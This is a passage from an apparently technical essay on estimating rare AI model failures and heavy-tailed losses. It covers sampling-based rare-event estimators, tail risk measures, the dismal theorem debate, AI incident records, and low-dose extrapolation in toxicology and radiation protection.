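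The 74.0% figure is not a failure rate, because it counts a query that fails once in 10,000 attempts the same as one that fails every other time. It also includes the automated judge's false alarms. If the judge raised one false alarm per 10,000 answers, those alone would affect 63% of the queries. False alarms are unlikely to explain most of the rise, given the low figure for Olmo-3-7B, unless the judge makes more mistakes with some models than with others.

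Importance sampling matched the results of this brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Angell and colleagues report that 500 answers are enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. The comparison is weakest for failures this rare, because even 10,000 brute-force answers will often contain none, which leaves the brute-force estimate too noisy to check the importance-sampling estimate.

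In theory, the best proposal would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the released model gives them. Every answer would then have the same weight, equal to the failure rate, so anyone who could build this proposal would already know the failure rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same circularity in methods that guide a search with a score. The ideal score for a partial answer is the probability that it will end in a failure. Before the model has written anything, that probability is the failure rate the tester is trying to estimate.

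Testers have to use a rougher proposal, which may rarely or never produce some failures. The formula is correct on average as long as the proposal can give every harmful answer that the released model can. But if the proposal gives one kind of harmful answer only very rarely, most estimates will miss that kind and be too low, while an occasional estimate will include it with a huge weight and be much too high. Schwarzer and Niekum also object that the method has to produce many failures during testing. This is harmless when a failure is text that only a judge will read, but may be unacceptable when a failure does real damage.

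Dorman and colleagues reduce the dependence on a single proposal with umbrella sampling, which combines samples from several proposals biased to different degrees. They used it to estimate how often a tiny model trained on children's stories writes something very difficult to read. They chose this harmless stand-in for a dangerous failure because the model is small enough for them to generate millions of stories.

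*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) provides evidence of the problem with neglected failures. In its main example, a model has to write code that compares two secret tokens, and the code's running time must not reveal anything about them. The model fails if it writes an ordinary comparison. After training on secure code, it does this so rarely that 2,000 answers usually contain no failure.

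Their method, ALE, combines the two families. It measures the failure rate in an altered version of the model where failures are common, and uses the same answers to calculate how quickly the logarithm of the rate is changing. It then extends that trend back to the released model. In the main example, the altered version failed in 124 of 1,024 answers, enough for an estimate. Across 41 cases, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

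Reichherzer and colleagues also calculated an importance-sampling estimate from the same answers. It was more accurate than extending the trend for short pieces of code, where the failure takes only one form. In longer functions, failures take several forms, and the altered model does not always reproduce them. Importance sampling was sometimes far off in these cases, and extending the trend avoided the largest errors. Extending the trend requires a different assumption, that the logarithm of the failure rate changes steadily all the way back to the released model. In the main example, the trend did not hold just above the range the researchers had fitted, and they attribute part of its accuracy below that range to luck.

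### Reaching a rare failure in steps

Subset simulation needs no second model. It replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones, each of which includes the next. If every failure F belongs to a larger event B, and B belongs to a still larger event A, then:

P(F) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(F given B)

An event with a probability of one in a thousand can thus become three steps with a probability of one in ten each.

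Suppose the failure is an absurdly long answer, which wastes money and computing power. The tester gives the model 100 random prompts and finds that the ten longest answers exceed 800 words. The tester then makes slight variations of those ten prompts until there are 100 again, replacing any variant whose answer falls below 800 words with the prompt it came from. The ten longest of the new answers might exceed 2,000 words, which becomes the next threshold. If 40 of the 100 answers count as failures after three such rounds, the estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.04%. This takes about 400 answers. At that failure rate, 400 random prompts would produce no failures 85% of the time.

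In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to overlong and repetitive answers. Their method, RareTrap, needs only the text of the model's answers, so it also works on commercial models that outsiders cannot inspect. They tested ten models with publicly available parameters and, for overlong answers only, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some estimates took as few as 200 answers.

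Subset simulation works well for answer length because length increases gradually, so a fairly long answer is a step towards a very long one. Refusals to explain how to make a weapon may not vary in degree, and if all the early answers are equally firm refusals, the tester has no way to choose which prompts to keep. Like the other approaches, subset simulation can also miss a kind of failure entirely. After several rounds, all the surviving prompts descend from a few of the original hundred, so they may all lead to the same kind of failure.

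*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works in steps while the model is writing its answers. For example, the model begins 100 answers to the same prompt, each with a weight of 1/100. After a few words, the method uses the model's internal activity to judge which answers seem to be heading for a failure. It might replace one of these with ten copies, each with a weight of 1/1,000, and let the model continue them independently. If two of the ten end in a failure, they add 2/1,000 to the estimate. To keep the number of answers at 100, the method discards some that seem less likely to fail and transfers their weight to similar ones that remain.

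All the text comes from the original model, so there is no proposal to correct for. The estimate is right on average no matter how the method chooses which beginnings to copy, and a poor choice only makes it noisier. If a developer later changes the definition of a failure, they can reuse the same answers, whereas a proposal built for the old definition may rarely produce failures of the new kind.

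### Low-probability estimation

In 2025, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton posed a narrower problem, which they call low-probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a model ranks one particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next, when its inputs come from a precisely specified source. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* studies this problem for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

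One of Wu and Hilton's approaches uses importance sampling to search for inputs that make the model choose a given token. For the rarest tokens, the search often finds none, so the estimate is exactly zero. As with a test that finds no failures, a zero estimate alone doesn't show whether the model is safe or the search missed such inputs.

Another approach avoids estimates of zero by using the model's internal activity. It splits each input's activity into a part that favours the token and a remainder, then combines every part with every remainder. 10,000 inputs therefore yield 100 million artificial combinations, some of which may trigger the token even if no real input did. The calculation assumes that the two parts are independent, which they often aren't, and its estimates for rare tokens tend to be too high.

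*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* instead applies a form of subset simulation to the internal activity, and compares the approaches on models with one, two and four layers (large models have dozens). When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, the new method was better on two of the models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, Wu and Hilton's approach could score better because its estimates tend to be too high. An estimator that tends to overestimate may therefore be the better choice for a developer deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough to set aside, even if it is less accurate. The paper proposes a scoring rule that makes this penalty explicit. Unlike the rules in earlier work, it also gives a finite score to an estimate of zero, so methods whose searches fail remain in the comparison.

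### What the estimates describe

These methods produce probabilities of different things, and a developer cannot multiply all of them by the number of uses.

| Method | Access needed | Held fixed | What the number describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line forecast (Anthropic) | Answers; token probabilities make it cheaper | The source of the queries | Risk in deployment, if the test queries resemble real ones |
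| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Token probabilities and a less safe version | The query | Failure rate for that query |
| RareTrap (Eshra and colleagues) | Answers only | The randomness of the answer, which is switched off | A common yardstick for comparing models |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Internal activity | The prompt | Failure rate for that prompt |
| ALE (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Full token probabilities from two versions | The prompt, or a specified set of prompts | Failure rate for those prompts |

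RareTrap's estimates are the furthest from a deployment rate. It creates prompts by using an auxiliary model to convert random numbers into strings of tokens, so the prompts and the estimated probability depend on which auxiliary model is used. Eshra and colleagues say that the results do not estimate how common a behaviour is in deployment. The results do allow a fair comparison between models, since every model faces the same source of prompts. If one model produces overlong answers ten times as often as another, that is a reason to investigate the first model, but real users' questions may trigger the behaviour much more or much less often.

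An estimate for a fixed prompt describes something that can happen in use, but only for that prompt. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a query, without trying to trick the model, can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A tester who wants a deployment rate therefore has to repeat the measurement over a representative sample of prompts, such as the real conversations in OpenAI's deployment simulation. Angell and colleagues also combined the two families of methods, using importance sampling to measure each query in a test set and extreme value theory to predict the average and worst risk among untested queries. Their approach removes one weakness of Anthropic's experiments, which mostly had to use the probability of an exact sentence as a substitute for the probability of harm, but it still depends on the test set including every important kind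 of query.

The need for access also limits who can check a claim that a failure is rare. Developers can use any of these methods on their own models, and anyone can use them on a model whose parameters are public. An outside auditor who sees only a commercial model's answers can use RareTrap, or sample repeatedly and extrapolate. RareTrap doesn't give a failure rate for deployment, and repeated sampling can take hundreds of answers for each query.

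## When a few rare events carry most of the loss

Expected loss depends on both the failure rate and s, the average severity of a failure, so even a perfect estimate of the rate is not enough to calculate it. If a few very severe failures account for most of the loss, an assessor who has studied a hundred ordinary failures may know very little about s.

### Exponential and Pareto losses

Suppose that two AI systems fail equally often and that a failure of either costs $6,000 on average. In one system, losses follow an exponential distribution, so the probability that a loss X exceeds an amount x is:

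P(X > x) = e^(−x/6,000)

Each additional $13,800 makes a loss ten times less likely. In the other system, losses follow a Pareto distribution, the standard example of a heavy tail:

P(X > x) = (x_m/x)^α, for any x above x_m

Here x_m is the smallest possible loss, and α determines how quickly larger losses become less likely. With x_m = $1,000 and α = 1.2, the mean is again $6,000. But a loss ten times as large is now only about 16 times less likely, whatever the starting size. About one failure in 4,000 costs more than $1 million, whereas in the exponential system the probability of such a loss is below one in 10^72.

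The mean of a Pareto distribution, αx_m/(α − 1), is finite only if α is above 1, and the variance only if α is above 2. When the mean is finite, the worst fraction q of events accounts for a share q^(1 − 1/α) of the expected loss. The worst 1% of events account for 46% of the expected loss when α = 1.2 (0.01^(1/6)) and 4.6% when α = 3 (0.01^(2/3)).

| Worst events | Exponential | Pareto, α = 3 | Pareto, α = 1.2 |
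|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5.6% | 4.6% | 46% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 32% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0015% | 0.01% | 10% |

An assessor who left out the worst one in a million events would miss almost none of the expected loss if α were 3, but a tenth of it if α were 1.2. At α = 3, the worst 1% of events account for slightly less of the loss than in the exponential case, even though the Pareto tail is heavier. The heavier tail shows only among rarer events, where there are fewer data.

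### Why past losses usually average too low

Suppose an assessor collects 100 losses from the system with α = 1.2. There is a 37% chance that none of them is among the worst 1% of losses the system produces. If none is, their average will typically be around $3,250, little more than half the true mean. But a single loss of $1 million would add $10,000 to the average. If many assessors did this independently, most would underestimate the mean and a few would greatly overestimate it.

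For α between 1 and 2, the proportion of assessors whose average is too low approaches 1/α as they collect more losses. At α = 1.2, that limit is 83%, and although the error shrinks, halving it takes about 64 times as many losses. If α is 1 or less, the losses have no finite mean for the average to approach.

Engineers who study power cuts have the same difficulty. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) finds that the number of outages per event has a power-law tail, which makes ordinary metrics vary excessively. The paper takes logarithms to make the metric steadier, but an average of logarithms no longer gives the expected loss.

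### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks and insurers often summarise a tail in one number. The 95% value at risk is the loss that only 5% of events exceed. The 95% expected shortfall is the average loss within that worst 5%. For the two systems above:

| | Exponential | Pareto, α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| 95% value at risk | $18,000 | $12,100 |
| 95% expected shortfall | $24,000 | $72,800 |
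| 99% value at risk | $27,600 | $46,400 |
| 99% expected shortfall | $33,600 | $278,500 |

The Pareto system looks safer when judged by its 95% value at risk, because value at risk doesn't reflect the size of losses beyond the chosen percentile. For example, a system with a 0.9% chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss, and no losses otherwise, has an annual 99% value at risk of zero.

The expected shortfall of the same system is $900 million, so this measure does reflect the catastrophe. But it would also be $900 million for a system with a 1% chance of losing exactly that amount, so it doesn't show how losses vary within the tail. Expected shortfall is also hard to estimate. A record of 1,000 losses contains only ten from the worst 1%, and their average usually understates the true expected shortfall for the same reason that the overall average understates the true mean.

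### The dismal theorem

An assessor could try to avoid these problems by cutting off the tail at some very improbable loss. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that for some catastrophes no cut-off is safe. His "dismal theorem" rests on four premises:

1. **Risk aversion.** An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. In the standard version, its value is C^(−η), where C is consumption as a share of today's level and η measures risk aversion. If η = 2, an extra unit is worth 10,000 times as much to a society whose consumption has fallen to 1% of today's.
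2. **An unknown scale.** The size of future shocks depends on a multiplier that nobody knows exactly. In the climate example, it is roughly how strongly temperature responds to greenhouse gases.
3. **Limited evidence.** People estimate the multiplier from a finite number of observations, and their prior beliefs do not rule out very large values.
4. **No limit on losses.** Consumption can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

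Uncertainty about the multiplier makes the tail heavy. Even if shocks follow a bell curve for any given multiplier, averaging over its possible values produces a distribution with a Pareto-like tail. More observations thin this tail, but no finite number of them makes it exponential.

Weitzman measures the size of a disaster by the fall in the logarithm of consumption. The probability of a disaster falls as a power of its size, while the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially with size. The exponential rise eventually outpaces the fall in probability, so their product grows without limit. The amount that society should give up today for one guaranteed unit of future consumption is then infinite.

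Weitzman did not take the infinity literally, so he put a floor under consumption, based on how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. One plausible value for this willingness to pay puts the floor at 1% of today's consumption, and a value ten times higher puts it at 0.1%. With η = 2, the lower floor makes an extra unit of consumption in the worst case a hundred times more valuable, and nobody knows which floor is right.

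Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepted that the choice of distribution matters but concluded that the theorem's conditions rarely hold. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected to the theorem's utility function. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even when the probability of impact is 10^(−1,000,000). But societies accept tiny risks of ruin when prevention is expensive enough. Weitzman's proof covers every utility function whose relative risk aversion stays above some positive level, so avoiding the result by changing the utility function requires assuming that the value of an extra unit of consumption stops rising as consumption approaches zero.

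Nordhaus also questioned whether losses are unbounded. He concluded from 400,000 years of ice-core data that doubling carbon dioxide would cause at most about 12 °C of warming. Weitzman had already argued that such a limit would not be enough to bound the losses, because nobody knows how much damage extreme warming would do.

Even a heavy tail without a limit may not be heavy enough for the theorem to apply. In Nordhaus's simplified version, the probability density of very low consumption c is proportional to c^k, and the theorem requires η to be at least k + 1. His data on falls in output across 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 gave estimates of k mostly around 4, and around 2.4 for the very worst declines. Even with the lower estimate, η would have to be at least about 3.4, whereas Weitzman considered a value of 2 plausible. But these declines happened in single countries while the rest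 of the world economy continued to function, so they are weak evidence about a collapse that affects everyone.

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) conceded that the infinite result is easy to make finite by changing the utility function or cutting off the tail. The finite result depends heavily on how the analyst makes the change.

Nordhaus offers a practical way to check whether rare events determine the result. Someone writing a building code for earthquakes can first consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year, then repeat the analysis with cutoffs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the recommended distance from the fault levels off, the analyst can ignore anything rarer, but if it keeps growing, the recommendation depends on the rarest earthquakes.

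Both economists agree that a credible limit on losses removes the problem, and developers can sometimes impose one. If the Pareto system with α = 1.2 handled payments, a hard limit of $46,400 per failure would reduce the mean loss from $6,000 to about $3,700 and make the far tail irrelevant. It is much harder to limit the losses from a system that might help someone make a weapon.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

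A developer might answer that the catastrophe is too improbable to matter, and cite a calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

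Suppose that a report puts the risk at one in a billion, so P(X|A) = 10^(−9). Suppose also that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. Then:

P(X) = 10^(−9) × 0.999 + 10^(−3) × 10^(−3) ≈ 10^(−6)

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the chance of error, so refining the original calculation would make almost no difference.

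The assumed one-in-a-thousand chance of error is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in leading journals. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The actual yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

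There is much less evidence about P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, and the result depends on it just as strongly:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |

Before an American particle collider opened at Brookhaven, a safety analysis estimated that the risk of it creating matter that could destroy the Earth was below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance that something was wrong. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found that the analysis had wrongly treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be alive to observe the alternative. Their corrected limit was even lower, at one in a trillion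 per year. The case supports the claim that experts overlook errors, but it also shows that a flawed safety argument can have a true conclusion.

An estimate already close to zero has almost no room to fall, so the objection that an error could just as easily mean a lower true risk has little force. Another objection is that the argument of Ord and colleagues might be flawed. They reply that even if there is a 90% chance that the report's figure should stand, the remaining 10% would raise the risk from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

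A second, independent argument reduces the risk. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN combined three arguments about black holes in this way, although arguments that share a theory can fail together. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of the physicists behind that case spoke of probabilities below 10^(−40), but a figure that small assumes that the physics is right.

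The same reasoning applies to a forecast that a model will give dangerous instructions once in a billion answers. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the test set lacks an important kind of query, and that in that case the true rate is one in 100,000. The expected rate is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the forecast. (Whether anyone may treat such a probability as zero is a separate question.)

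### Records of AI incidents

To estimate α for AI failures, an analyst would need a long list of losses in money or lives. Many incident databases record severity only in ordered categories, such as minor, moderate and severe. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed 1,498 incidents from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology tracker that rates each one on ten kinds of harm. Using Gini indices, which are best known as measures of income inequality, it found the strongest concentration in environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms. This may help regulators decide where to look first. But the categories have no amounts attached, so an analyst cannot use the result to calculate what share of the total loss came from the worst 1% of incidents.

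In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) measured severity in a controlled test. He put 10,000 factual questions to 21 models with publicly available parameters and had other models grade each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (fabricated). Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, had the same error rate of 58.6%, but their errors differed in severity. In the upper part of the scale, errors became about 4.5 times rarer with each extra point for DeepSeek and 13 times rarer for Ministral.

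If each point meant ten times as much harm, these figures would correspond to α = 0.66 for DeepSeek and α = 1.12 for Ministral. Without an upper limit on harm, mean harm would then be infinite for DeepSeek and finite for Ministral. But nobody has established how much harm a point represents, and the scale stops at 4, so the test cannot show whether the tail is heavy in the mathematical sense. The results also depend on the details of the scale, since using five levels instead of nine produced a ranking of the models almost unrelated to the original.

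Wang also tried to predict severe errors on hard questions from the errors on easy ones. The prediction was too low for 17 of the 21 models and too high for none. Hard questions made errors more common at every level of severity, which no one could have seen from the easy questions alone. An assessor who extrapolates from everyday errors could underestimate how common severe failures are in the same way.

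Records of real incidents also leave most incidents out. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six filters: someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, and then the report has to be picked up for the database and judged relevant. If ordinary incidents had a 50% chance of passing each filter and dramatic ones had a 90% chance, the database would include 1.6% of ordinary incidents and 53% of dramatic ones. The ratio of dramatic to ordinary incidents would then be about 34 times higher in the database than in reality. The database would still miss grave harms that nobody had traced to AI, such as those from a biased decision system that harms many people in slightly different ways.

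Severity ratings can leave even famous disasters out of the tail. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) examined incidents involving automated vehicles and found that 96% were rated negligible or minor. The fatal crashes of a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018 were not rated "severe", so a curve fitted to those ratings would have underestimated the tail.

Company disclosures do not reliably show how much AI incidents cost. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that US-listed companies disclosed to investors. When a company had not disclosed the relevant risk, the study could not establish whether the incident had cost the company nothing or the company had not reported the cost. The sample also excluded OpenAI because it is private, although it was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

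Insurers have a direct financial interest in accurate loss estimates. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists conditions for insuring a risk, including that losses are independent and that the largest possible loss is limited. A heavy tail without a cap violates the second condition. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that tables of past losses will soon be out of date because AI changes so quickly. It proposes using red teaming to find the upper end of a system's losses, but red teaming only covers the kinds of attack that the testers try.

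Another option is to borrow data from a related field. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) sorted 10,037 public cyber incidents into categories of loss and found a category for all but one. It used the incidents to check that its categories were complete, and explicitly did not use them to estimate how often AI agents will cause claims. A more direct source would be near misses, failures that someone catches before they do harm. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends getting near-miss data from the organisations that run the systems, and notes that aviation has a mature system for reporting near misses while AI in healthcare does not.

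### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

When there is no record of the worst cases, engineers can estimate their probability from the steps that would lead to them. The nuclear industry developed this method, called probabilistic risk assessment, for reactor accidents. An analyst traces each path from an initial fault to the final harm and estimates the probability of every step given the ones before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the path, and adding up the separate paths gives the total. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) supports applying the method to AI but warns that AI systems adapt to new contexts and are hard to inspect, so an analyst may not know all the paths.

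*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) observes that developers' safety frameworks mostly measure what a model can do, which is only the source of the risk. It sets out six steps for turning these measurements into a statement about harm, for example that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies this method to cyberattacks. It estimates the risk without AI, then estimates how AI changes each factor, and combines the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which events make others more likely. Some estimates come from human experts and others from language models.

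*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that attackers are especially hard to model because they adapt to new defences, which makes models based on past data obsolete. Under the methodology, analysts compare forecasts with events and review a model if, for example, it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears. This works for common losses but hardly at all for rare, extreme ones. If AI raised the chance of a catastrophic attack from 1% to 10% a year, there would still be a 90% chance of seeing no such attack in the following year.

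Analysts can also specify the tail themselves. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) starts with a distribution fitted to conventional warehouse robots and adds a small probability ε of an extreme failure drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. Experts choose ε and the heaviness of the tail, ξ (which corresponds to 1/α for large losses), and adjust both as data arrive.

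Suppose that ordinary failures cost $1,000 on average, and that a fraction ε = 0.1% of failures are extreme, with an average cost of $1 million divided by (1 − ξ). An expert who chooses ξ = 0.5 gets an expected loss of about $3,000 per failure, while one who chooses ξ = 0.9 gets about $11,000. A record of 1,000 failures would contain about one extreme loss, far too few to show which expert is right.

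## How toxicology and radiation protection reason about low doses

Toxicologists and radiation experts also have to estimate risks they cannot observe, although their difficulty is with small doses rather than extreme losses. They can count tumours in rats that ate a large amount of a chemical, or cancers among the survivors of an atomic bomb. Most people receive doses hundreds or thousands of times smaller, and any effect is too small to distinguish from the illnesses they would have had anyway. Estimating it means extending the dose-response curve below the observed doses, and several very different curves usually fit the data.

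### Five curves that agree at high doses

Let d be the dose and E(d) the extra risk, meaning the probability of harm on top of the risk that an unexposed person already has. The main candidates for E(d) are:

- In a threshold model, the extra risk is zero up to some dose and rises from there.
- In the linear no-threshold model, E(d) = kd, so a tenth of the dose brings a tenth of the risk.
- In a linear-quadratic model, E(d) = αd + βd². Radiation biologists often explain the two terms by the tracks that radiation leaves in a cell. One track can do the damage alone, which makes the risk proportional to the dose, or two tracks can do it together, which makes the risk proportional to the square of the dose.
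- In a supralinear model, each unit of dose does more harm at low doses than at high ones, perhaps because the most sensitive people or tissues respond first.
- In hormesis, a small dose helps, perhaps by stimulating the body's repair mechanisms, and only larger doses do harm.

Here is one invented curve of each kind, with the dose in arbitrary units and the extra risk in per cent:

| Curve | E(d) | d = 100 | d = 50 | d = 10 | d = 1 |
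|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 5 | 10(d − 5)/95 above 5 | 10 | 4.7 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Linear no-threshold | 0.1d | 10 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Linear-quadratic | 0.08d + 0.0002d² | 10 | 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Supralinear | 0.09d + 1 − e^(−d/2) | 10 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 0.48 |
| Hormesis | 0.1d − 0.2d × e^(−d/5) | 10 | 5.0 | 0.73 | −0.06 |

At a dose of 50, the curves differ by at most one percentage point, or half an animal in a group of 50. No ordinary experiment could distinguish them. But if a million people each received a dose of 1, the linear model would predict 1,000 extra cases, the threshold model none and the supralinear model about 4,800. The hormesis model would predict about 640 fewer cases than without the exposure.

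### What "no observed effect" means

If 50 animals receive a dose and none falls ill, the 95% upper bound on the true rate of illness is 5.8%, by the exact calculation behind the rule of three. A dose that made 5.8% of people ill would be a public health disaster, yet at that rate one 50-animal experiment in twenty would show no illness.

This calculation assumes that unexposed animals never get the disease. Cancer is common without any exposure, and David Brenner, a radiation researcher at Columbia University, told WXXI News' *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) that researchers are looking for a very small increase over a very large background. About 20% of Americans die of a solid cancer, which means any cancer except those of the blood. Suppose that radiation raises this risk by 52% per gray, the estimate from a large study of nuclear workers.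 (The gray, or Gy, measures the energy that the body absorbs. An abdominal CT scan delivers roughly 10 thousandths of a gray, or 10 mGy.) For an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need an exposed and an unexposed group of this size:

| Dose | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 100 mGy | 24,000 |
| 10 mGy | 2.3 million |
| 1 mGy | 230 million |

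Each tenfold reduction in dose multiplies the number of people a study needs by 100, because random error shrinks only with the square root of group size. At 1 mGy, a study of a few thousand people that finds no effect provides almost no evidence about whether the dose is harmful.

### How regulators set safe levels

The traditional method starts from the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest tested dose at which researchers found no significant increase in harm. Suppose rats eat 1, 10 or 100 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight each day, and only the highest dose visibly damages their livers. The NOAEL is then 10. Regulators divide it by uncertainty factors, traditionally 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats and another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. The acceptable intake is therefore 0.1 milligrams per kilogram a day.

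The factor of 100 reduces the dose, but how much it reduces the risk depends on the dose-response curve. If the NOAEL is below a true threshold, the remaining risk may well be zero. If the curve is a straight line through zero and the true rate at the NOAEL was 5.8%, the remaining risk is 0.058%, or 580 cases in a million people.

The NOAEL also rewards poor experiments. If a dose harms 5% of animals, a test on ten animals will show no harm 60% of the time, compared with 8% for a test on 50. A manufacturer who uses fewer animals will therefore tend to get a higher "safe" dose.

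The benchmark dose avoids this problem. Toxicologists fit a curve to the results from all the tested doses and find the dose that would produce a chosen extra risk, often 10%. They use the lower confidence limit on that dose as the starting point. A small experiment gives a wider confidence interval and therefore a lower starting point, so the manufacturer has a reason to run a larger experiment.

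Toxicologists treat genotoxic carcinogens, which cause cancer by damaging DNA, differently because even one damaged cell might become a tumour. American regulators usually draw a straight line from the benchmark dose to zero. If the lower limit of the 10% benchmark dose is 10 milligrams per kilogram a day, an intake of 0.001 milligrams per kilogram a day gives a risk of one in 100,000. The regulator can then set a cut-off for risk, such as one in a million, and calculate the corresponding dose.

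European food regulators prefer the margin of exposure, which is the benchmark dose limit divided by the amount people consume. In this example the margin is 10,000, and the European Food Safety Authority generally considers such a substance to be of low concern at that margin or higher. A margin of 10,000 always corresponds to a risk of one in 100,000 under straight-line extrapolation. The two methods therefore use the same information, but regulators who use the margin of exposure don't have to state a risk that nobody has measured.

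### Individual thresholds and population curves

In *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception*, Rhomberg, Goodman and colleagues (2011) say that the practice of extrapolating the risks of genotoxic chemicals to low doses in a straight line came from radiation research. They were responding to *Science and Decisions*, a 2009 report by a US National Research Council committee, which argued that many effects other than cancer might also be linear at low doses. The committee's main arguments allow for every individual to have a threshold, meaning a dose below which the effect does not occur in that person.

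One argument that a population has no threshold dose is that people differ in tolerance. Suppose each person stays well up to a personal threshold and falls ill above it. The median threshold is 100, and the logarithms of the thresholds follow a bell curve in which one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of three. A dose of 10 then makes 1.8% of people ill, and a dose of 1 makes 14 in a million ill. Any dose, however small, would make someone ill in a large enough population.

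But the risk falls faster than it would on a straight line. Reducing the dose from 10 to 1 cuts the risk by a factor of about 1,300 rather than ten. Rhomberg and colleagues object that differences in sensitivity broaden the curve without making it linear. The risk can be proportional to a very small dose only if some people have thresholds of practically zero.

The other argument explains why there might be such people. A new exposure may add to a process that is already making people ill, so those closest to their limit need very little more. Let R(x) be the proportion of people who fall ill at a total dose x, and let b be the background, expressed as an equivalent dose. The new dose d then adds:

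R(b + d) − R(b) ≈ R′(b)d

R′(b) is the slope of the curve at the background dose. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough distance, so the extra risk is roughly proportional to d as long as d is small and the slope at b is above zero. In the example, a background dose of 10 makes 1.8% of people ill. An extra dose of 1 raises this by 0.42 percentage points (the approximation gives 0.40), or 4,200 people in a million. With no background, the same dose would make 14 people in a million ill. An extra dose of 2 adds about twice as much risk as an extra dose of 1.

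Bogen (2016), in *Linear-No-Threshold Default Assumptions for Noncancer and Nongenotoxic Cancer Risks*, rejected both arguments. He showed that variation in tolerance need not produce a linear curve, and he called the argument from background either false or effectively meaningless. Two S-shaped curves added together can produce data that look linear, but the combined curve may drop steeply just below the lowest observed dose. A straight line would then overestimate the risk by a growing factor as the dose falls.

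In his reply, *Bogen's Critique of Linear-No-Threshold Default Assumptions*, Crump (2017) accepted the objection about tolerance and outlined a general proof of it. But he noted that variation in tolerance still removes the population's threshold, and that small changes to the assumptions can make the curve linear. He also replied that Bogen had not refuted the mathematics of the background argument or shown how often a new exposure adds to an existing process. Crump agreed that the slope at low doses could in theory be unrelated to the slope at high doses, but he thought it reasonable to expect some relationship between them.

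The example above can support either of them. With a background of 10, a straight line drawn from the risk at a total dose of 100 overestimates the slope at low doses by only a third. With a background of 3, which makes 0.07% of people ill, it overestimates the slope about sevenfold. Animal experiments cannot settle the question, because the relevant background is the human one.

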